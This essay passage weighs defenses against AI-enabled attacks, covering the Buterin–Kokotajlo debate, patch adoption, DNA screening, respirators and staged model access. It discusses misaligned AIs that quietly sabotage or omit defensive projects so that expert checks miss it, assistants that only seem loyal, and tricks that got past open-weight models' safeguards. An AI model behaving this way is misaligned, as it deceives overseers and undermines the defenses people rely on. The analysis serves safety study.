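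Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, doubts that either condition will hold. In his comments on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, he agrees that a rival company with a friendly superintelligence could prepare and install the countermeasures quickly enough. But he expects the leading companies to merge with their rivals or drive them out of business, and he thinks the most advanced AIs may all be misaligned, pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Such AIs could sabotage defensive projects or quietly neglect the ones that mattered. He also thinks a friendly AI six months behind the leader would probably lose. He would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of one another, but he expects a company that takes the time to make its AI trustworthy to fall more than three months behind.

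The researcher Tom Davidson replied that six months seems short compared with the years it would take to build physical infrastructure and carry out a takeover. Whether he is right depends on how fast industry grows. Suppose the leader and the follower both double their robots and factories every d months, and the follower is L months behind. The follower then always has

2^(−L/d)

of the leader's capacity. With a lag of six months, this is 71% if capacity doubles every year, but only 12.5% if it doubles every two months.

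A low ratio matters more in a war than in an effort to install filters, because an army has to match the enemy's army, while filters only have to be in place before the attack. A follower with an eighth of the leader's capacity may still have plenty of time to install ten million filters. Davidson's reply therefore defends Buterin's claim about filters better than it answers Kokotajlo's fear of losing a war.

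The reply also assumes that the attacker has to wait. An AI that depends on human workers to run its power plants has reason to build replacements for them before it attacks, but a terrorist group with an engineered virus has no such reason to wait and could attack before the filters leave the factory.

Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagree about whether people would notice sabotage. Davidson suggests asking the AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and comparing its list with one from human experts. If the AI left out a very good idea, that would be suspicious, and the developers could train it not to hold back. Kokotajlo answers that experts rarely agree on what a company should do, so an AI could fund many impressive projects and omit the few that threatened it without the experts ever agreeing that something was wrong. Davidson himself doubts that a company would go to this much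 trouble.

In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, questions whether anyone will build the defenses even if AI makes them possible. Some people have developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots, and he asks why nobody had already built an AI to talk them out of these beliefs. One missing product is weak evidence about the future, but it shows that having the technology for a defensive tool is not enough, because someone also has to want the tool enough to pay for it.

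### What cheap skilled labor cannot replace

Even if AI systems remain loyal and capable, people may not let them do the work. *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) argues that good artificial general intelligences (AGIs), systems with roughly human abilities in all areas, would often fail to stop bad ones. This is partly because attacking is easier than defending, but also because people would not trust the good AGIs enough and would limit their resources. Byrnes also expects responsible owners to be reluctant to use them aggressively. He doubts that better cybersecurity or societal resilience would solve these problems.

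Ordinary organizations have similar reasons to hold an AI back. The table sorts the barriers from earlier sections by a rough judgment of how much an unlimited supply of cheap, skilled labor would help overcome them.

| Barrier | Effect of cheap skilled labor | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten systems | Large | Giving the AI access to the whole network |
| Too few security staff | Large | Choosing a service and letting it make changes |
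| No patch for old software | Large if the source code still exists | Certification of medical and industrial devices |
| Fear of a faulty patch | Moderate, through more testing | Faults that appear only on the working system |
| Downtime | Small, through better scheduling | Lost business or delayed care during a restart |
| Permission | Very small | Approval from each owner and department |
| Liability | Very small | Deciding who pays if the AI causes damage |
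| Refusal of vaccines | Very small | Distrust of the vaccine or of the people offering it |
| Air filters and lamps | Small without capable robots | Equipment, money and access to each building |

Permission can be the main barrier to adoption even when installation is fully automated. In August 2003, a worm called Welchia spread through the same Windows flaw as Blaster, another worm that had infected huge numbers of computers that month. Welchia deleted Blaster, downloaded and installed Microsoft's patch, and restarted the machine. But it produced so much traffic that it disrupted the networks it was supposed to protect, and entering other people's computers was still illegal. An AI could write a far better Welchia today, but the computers' owners would have the same objections.

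Governments have been cautious about acting without the owners' consent. In 2021, a US court allowed the FBI to remove tools that hackers had left on hundreds of Microsoft Exchange mail servers. The FBI left it to the owners to patch the flaw that had let the hackers in.

Liability could make firms more cautious about using AI even as the technology improves. Suppose an AI system installs a patch without asking, and the patch stops a hospital's infusion pumps. The hospital, its insurer and the pump maker may have to go to court to settle who is responsible, which would be clearer if a technician had installed it. A manager who cannot tell who would pay has good reason to require human sign-off, which delays the patch until someone has time to approve it.

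How much AI can shorten the wait for a patch depends on how much of that wait is skilled work. If a share f of a delay T is work that AI does s times as fast, and the rest stays the same, the new delay is

T × (1 − f + f/s)

Moody's median delay for flaws that attackers already exploit is 87 days. An AI that does skilled work ten times as fast as people would cut this to 24 days if skilled work makes up 80% of the delay, but only to 71 days if it makes up 20%. In the second case, even an infinitely fast AI could not bring the delay below about 70 days. The study of two healthcare organizations, in which coordination was the most prominent cause of delay, suggests that the share of skilled work is often low in hospitals. It is probably higher in a small firm that has nobody to do the patching, provided the owner is willing to hand the job over.

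Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, generalize this to most uses of AI. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on how fast people and organizations change than on what AI can do. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argued that where safety matters most, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. If that applies to hospitals and power companies, the organizations whose failure would do the most harm will be among the last to use AI to protect themselves. Attackers do not have to wait for approval in the same way, so slow institutions hold back defenders more than attackers.

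Kapoor and colleagues still want societal resilience to become central, and they consider it the most neglected defense against AI's risks. They also criticize people who identify a bottleneck and stop there. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. They argue that the next question is how to make the trials faster without making them less safe.

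An organization can ask the same question about its own approvals. In a consultant's essay, *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, Neely (2026) observes that some approval rules exist for good reasons and others are habit, and that managers have to work out which are which. A hospital might decide once, before any particular patch arrives, that restarting an intensive care monitor always requires a doctor's consent, but that an automated system may restart the booking computers any night between two and four.

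Such a decision can save more time than the AI does. In the earlier example, a hospital took eight weeks to install a patch, and doing the skilled work instantly saved only two of them. A standing agreement that cut the negotiation over a restart from six weeks to one would reduce the total to three weeks without any AI. With both, the hospital would install the patch in one week.

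## Defenses that need few adopters

The objection's fifth premise is that no design that needs few adopters can replace the defenses that need many. Four designs might do so.

| Design | Who has to act | What it protects | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers and choke points | A few dozen software makers; every seller of synthetic DNA | Users of the software; everyone, against engineered pathogens | A supplier's mistake reaches all its customers; one DNA seller that doesn't screen is enough for an attacker |
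| Equipment for essential workers | One government to buy it, tens of millions of workers to wear it | Food, water, power and other basic services | Workers catch the disease at home |
| Tools for decision-makers | Probably thousands of politicians, officials and programmers | Collective decisions | One person with enough access gives in, or the tool itself is disloyal |
| Limits on attackers | Every developer or state that can build a strong model | Everyone, for a time | One developer releases a comparable model |

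### Operating systems, browsers and clouds

Project Glasswing focused on suppliers. Its 12 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic says their systems make up a very large portion of the world's shared attack surface. One early find was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let anyone crash a machine by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video tool built into many programs, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Users could not have avoided these flaws by being careful. The maintainers have patched both, but most of Glasswing's findings have no published fix.

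Suppliers can also create openings for attackers. Mozilla publishes the code of its security fixes before the finished update reaches Firefox's 200 million users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave those fixes to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. With about $1,000 of computing, the model produced an attack that could read a visitor's files and steal saved passwords as soon as a web page loaded. The attack worked against six recent releases. Automatic updates couldn't protect users because the update wasn't available yet. Mozilla could close this gap on its own by releasing updates sooner or keeping the fixes private until they ship.

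Suppliers protect only the products they still update, so an unsupported 15-year-old hospital scanner stays exposed. A supplier's mistake can also affect many customers at once, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did in 2024.

### Companies that print DNA

Laboratories buy DNA from companies that build it to a sequence the customer sends. These companies can screen each order by comparing it with sequences from dangerous pathogens and checking who the customer is. Screening requires no action from the public, and there are probably a few hundred of these companies at most.

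Nobody seems to have a reliable count of how many gene synthesis companies screen their orders. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen, has estimated that they hold about 80% of world capacity. That is a share of capacity, not of companies, and an attacker can order from a small company as easily as from a large one. By 2030, the nonprofit Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

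If 80% of companies screened orders and 90% of those recognized a dangerous one, a company picked at random would have a 72% chance of catching it. How much protection this gives depends on what the attacker knows and what happens after a refusal.

| Situation | Chance that the attacker gets the DNA |
|---|---|
| The attacker must guess which companies screen, and a caught order leads to arrest | 28% |
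| The attacker must guess, but a refusal has no consequences and there is time for five tries | 81% |
| The attacker knows a company that doesn't screen | 100% |

This is why one company that doesn't screen orders matters so much, and why Sentinel Bio also wants policies that keep attackers from finding out which companies might let an order through. Reporting refused orders also matters, because otherwise the attacker just goes to the next seller.

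In the United States, screening was voluntary until November 5, 2026, when the White House issued a national policy. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life science research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, and report the orders they flag. A researcher who breaks the rule can lose funding immediately, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

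Privately funded buyers can still use any supplier. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and may gain business by skipping it. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to merge two pending bills into a law covering all suppliers, and major US synthesis companies have endorsed rules for the whole domestic market. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that requirements for selling in the United States could spread screening abroad without a treaty.

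Benchtop synthesizers, machines that print DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory, could increase the number of choke points from a few hundred to thousands. The new policy requires built-in protection, so that the machine itself rejects any job that an approved screening program has not cleared. However, the rule covers only new machines, not those already in laboratories, as the biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall points out in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*. Monrad and colleagues know of nobody who works full-time on securing benchtop machines. They also warn that screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough, because methods for joining short pieces of DNA have improved, and that AI may help people evade current screening. They would give screening a lower priority if it became too weak.

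Screening DNA orders also doesn't prevent natural pandemics or stop pathogens made without ordered DNA. Gronvall supports screening as one measure among many and also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

### Equipment for essential workers

A deadly enough pandemic could bring down a society without infecting most of it, if the people who run power stations and deliver food fell ill or stayed home. In *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (2023), Anjali Gopal and colleagues propose equipping these workers well enough to keep working safely.

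A government can buy the equipment with one decision, but it has to buy a lot. Tens of millions of Americans did essential work by the broad definitions used during Covid. Equipping fewer workers is cheaper but riskier, because essential services depend on one another. If power, water, food, transport, health care and policing each had a 95% chance of continuing, and each needed all the others to last, the chance of keeping them running would be 74%.

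The quality of the equipment matters more here than in most total-effort defenses, since the workers are exposed day after day. US workplace rules credit a well-fitted half-face respirator with a tenfold cut in what the wearer breathes in, a full-face one with a fiftyfold cut, and the best powered hoods with a thousandfold cut. In a standard model, a person exposed to D infectious doses has a chance of infection of

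1 − e^(−D)

The table uses a hypothetical worker who, without protection, would breathe in five doses over the whole pandemic and so would almost certainly catch the disease.

| Equipment | Infected if protected during all exposure | Infected if 20% of exposure is unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Half-face respirator | 39% | 75% |
| Full-face respirator | 10% | 66% |
| Powered hood | 0.5% | 63% |

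A worker who wears a powered hood at work but has an infected child at home is hardly better off than one with a much cheaper mask. The plan therefore has to cover workers' households too, or house the workers separately, and either option requires more people to cooperate. Everyone else has to stay away from other people until the pandemic ends, which is also a kind of mass adoption, though fear of a lethal disease would make it easier.

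### Tools for decision-makers

Buterin's fallback defense against manipulation is to protect decision-makers. If collective decisions matter most and everything important happens within a single election cycle, he argues, the people who most need AI tools that resist manipulation are politicians, civil servants, and programmers and others at certain companies. He finds that many of them are already comfortable consulting several AIs. One pilot of such a tool is Message Checker, a Taiwanese phone app that scans for rumors and fraudulent links. He hopes that a person helped by a slightly weaker AI can resist manipulation by a stronger one.

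Whether protecting a few people is enough depends on whether a persuader must mislead most of them or only one. A persuader might have a 30% chance of misleading each member of a 101-member parliament, even when the members use the tools. If the chances are independent, the persuader would win a majority less than once in 50,000 attempts. But if any one of ten programmers could hand over control of a critical system, the same 30% chance would give the persuader a 97% chance of success. Requiring two programmers to approve every sensitive change might therefore achieve more than giving them better tools.

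The parliament loses most of its advantage if all its members use the same assistant. If the assistant misjudges a message, it does so for every member, and the chance that a majority is wrong could be as high as 30%.

Kokotajlo's comments in *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* raise a more basic difficulty, which is that in his scenario's darker ending nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. He predicts that Buterin would struggle to spell out who builds the tools and when, because nobody could build them before 2028, and by then the leading company and its AI might be undermining anyone who tried. An assistant that only seems loyal would be worse than none, because the people whose judgment matters most would listen to it.

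The fallback also expires. Over several elections, voters who lack the tools can replace the politicians who have them.

### Anthropic's access tiers

The remaining design tries to keep strong tools from attackers without changing the targets. On October 6, 2026, Anthropic merged Glasswing into its *Cyber Verification Program*, which gives security workers Anthropic's strongest models with fewer safeguards. The program has three tiers. Defense Access is for people who investigate attacks and confirm flaws, including individual researchers. Red Team Access is for organizations that break into systems with the owner's permission, and it allows each organization up to 75 users. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government.

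Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* how the access tiers performed in Anthropic's own test of multi-stage attacks. The safeguards stopped the ordinary public model at the first prompt every time. With Defense Access, they stopped 46 of 50 attempts. With Red Team Access, they stopped none, and the model completed 34, the same success rate as without safeguards. Anthropic still blocks some actions in that tier, such as deploying ransomware, but otherwise safety depends on choosing the right customers and watching what they do.

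Defenders must qualify for Defense Access, which brings back the adoption problem on a smaller scale. Applicants must already use two-factor login, and from December 15 that login must be phishing-resistant. An organization that is slow to adopt new technology may not meet these requirements, and may have no one who would think to apply. It can still use the ordinary models to patch known flaws, or hire a security firm that has access. Such organizations will probably benefit mostly through their suppliers.

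### How long a head start lasts

Restricted access helps until someone releases a comparable model without restrictions. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that delay by comparing open-weight models with closed ones on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated company networks. The best known of these networks would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. The open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

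In October, the research group Epoch AI got a similar result from its own index of cyber ability (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). A newer test, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), suggests that the gap has broadly held.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | What it matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
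| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | The best closed models 6–7 months earlier | 6–7 months |
| AISI, new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About 5 months |

The simulated networks have no active defenders, and AISI considers them weaker evidence than the short tasks because there are fewer networks than tasks. AISI also did little to elicit the open-weight models' best performance, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller.

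To see how much a head start this long helps, suppose defenders spend two months finding flaws and writing patches, and owners then install the patches at the pace implied by the 87-day median that Poireault reports.

| Head start | Share of systems patched when it ends |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 39% |
| 5 months | 52% |
| 7 months | 70% |
| 10 months | 86% |

The narrowing of the gap since 2025 has therefore hurt anyone who patches by hand. But even four months is plenty when the supplier installs the update. In 2009, a Chrome update reached 97% of users in three weeks. Staged access works best when the people with early access also control the updates, which is a good reason to give browser makers access before hospitals.

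Defenders get more than one head start. In *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, Kovacs (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten AISI's most difficult simulated network, which neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete. Each such advance gives defenders a few months' warning of what attackers will have next. It also brings a new batch of patches, often before owners have finished installing the previous batch.

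Slowing development could give defenders more warning, but only if the leader's rivals slow down too. If a company five months ahead of its rivals pauses for three months while they continue, its next model will give defenders about two months' head start. Buterin therefore favors a treaty on the most advanced hardware, which he considers the least intrusive and most robust way to slow risky AI. He expects military projects to demand exemptions, and thinks granting them might be worse than having no treaty.

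### Restriction needs adopters too

A treaty or an access program needs few participants, but it needs all of them. If five capable developers each independently had a 90% chance of restricting their model, the chance that all five would do so would be 59%. With 20 developers, it would be 12%. The number of developers able to build a model of any given strength grows every year. These defenses therefore have the same weakest-link problem as the example of the thousand contractors, with AI companies in the contractors' place.

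Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it could build complete attacks on its own. But less than six months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that models with similar abilities "have now arrived". The Chinese developer Z.ai had published GLM-5.3 with safeguards that simple tricks got around in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but government testers had found much the same problem with another Chinese model, Kimi K3. In July, a joint evaluation by the British institute and its US counterpart (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models but that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

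A developer cannot recall an open-weight model, and users can remove its safeguards. Attackers who wait for an open-weight model also pay less. AISI estimated that a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2.

Governments have hardly begun to address this. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models. It reportedly leaves out open-source models, so it would cover only developers who already restrict access.

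Restricting every developer could also deprive defenders of models they use. The AI platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the same article finds this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics within a week and a hospital cannot. Both could be right, since Hugging Face has engineers who can start using a new model the same day, while a hospital may not.

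### Sheep and wolves

Buterin wants defensive technology to "armor the sheep", protecting potential victims rather than hunting down every attacker. Finding every attacker would require watching everyone, which he thinks only a dominant power could do. In a world with several powers, each would see the others' surveillance as a threat. A powerful AI could also take over a central defense system and use it to attack. He concludes that a larger share of defense should come from the hard work of making the world less vulnerable.

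Kokotajlo replies that protecting every potential victim is sometimes not feasible. Societies catch murderers, for example, because they could not put everyone in body armor. He agrees that protecting everyone is better where it is possible, and wants to decide case by case. For superintelligence, he thinks it matters most that the most powerful AIs at any time have good values, and that weaker ones with bad values might be tolerable.

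The murder example works because most murderers kill one person and leave evidence, so police can catch them before they do much more harm, and the prospect of prison deters others. Someone who releases a contagious pathogen may do nearly all the damage before anyone knows there is a culprit. Police then have to stop the attack in advance, which requires the kind of surveillance that Buterin fears, or a choke point such as DNA screening. Ordinary cybercrime is closer to murder, because a gang has to attack repeatedly to make a living and every arrest prevents future attacks.

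Buterin and Kokotajlo also disagree less than the slogans suggest. Buterin's hardware treaty would restrict wolves too. Kokotajlo agrees that building up a single dominant AI and hoping it turns out well is dangerous, and that hostility to open-source AI carries risks. He would prefer countries to govern the technology together, in an arrangement he compares to the UN Security Council. Another commenter, Noah Weinberger, objects that each of the Council's five permanent members can veto whatever threatens its interests. The two that matter most here, the United States and China, are racing each other.

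### Who holds the choke point

Every choke point gives somebody power over the people who depend on it, which d/acc was meant to avoid, but the amount of power varies widely. Mozilla gains no new control over users when it repairs a flaw in Firefox. A DNA seller that screens gains the power to refuse customers, though under the new US policy a public agency will write the standards and test the screening programs. Hopkins discusses the risk that industry could still shape those standards in its own favor.

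Staged access concentrates power the most. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that AI companies now help decide which defenders may use the best tools. Anthropic's terms let it narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A foreign power company that wants the top tier must also pass a review in which the US government takes part. If relations between its country and the US worsened, the company might lose its best defense just when it needed it.

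Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run large security projects of this kind. That would take the decisions away from a company with products to sell. It would not satisfy Buterin, because a single body that distributes the world's strongest defensive tools would be worth capturing. Several such bodies in different countries would be harder to capture, but attackers could get the tools from whichever one guarded them least carefully.
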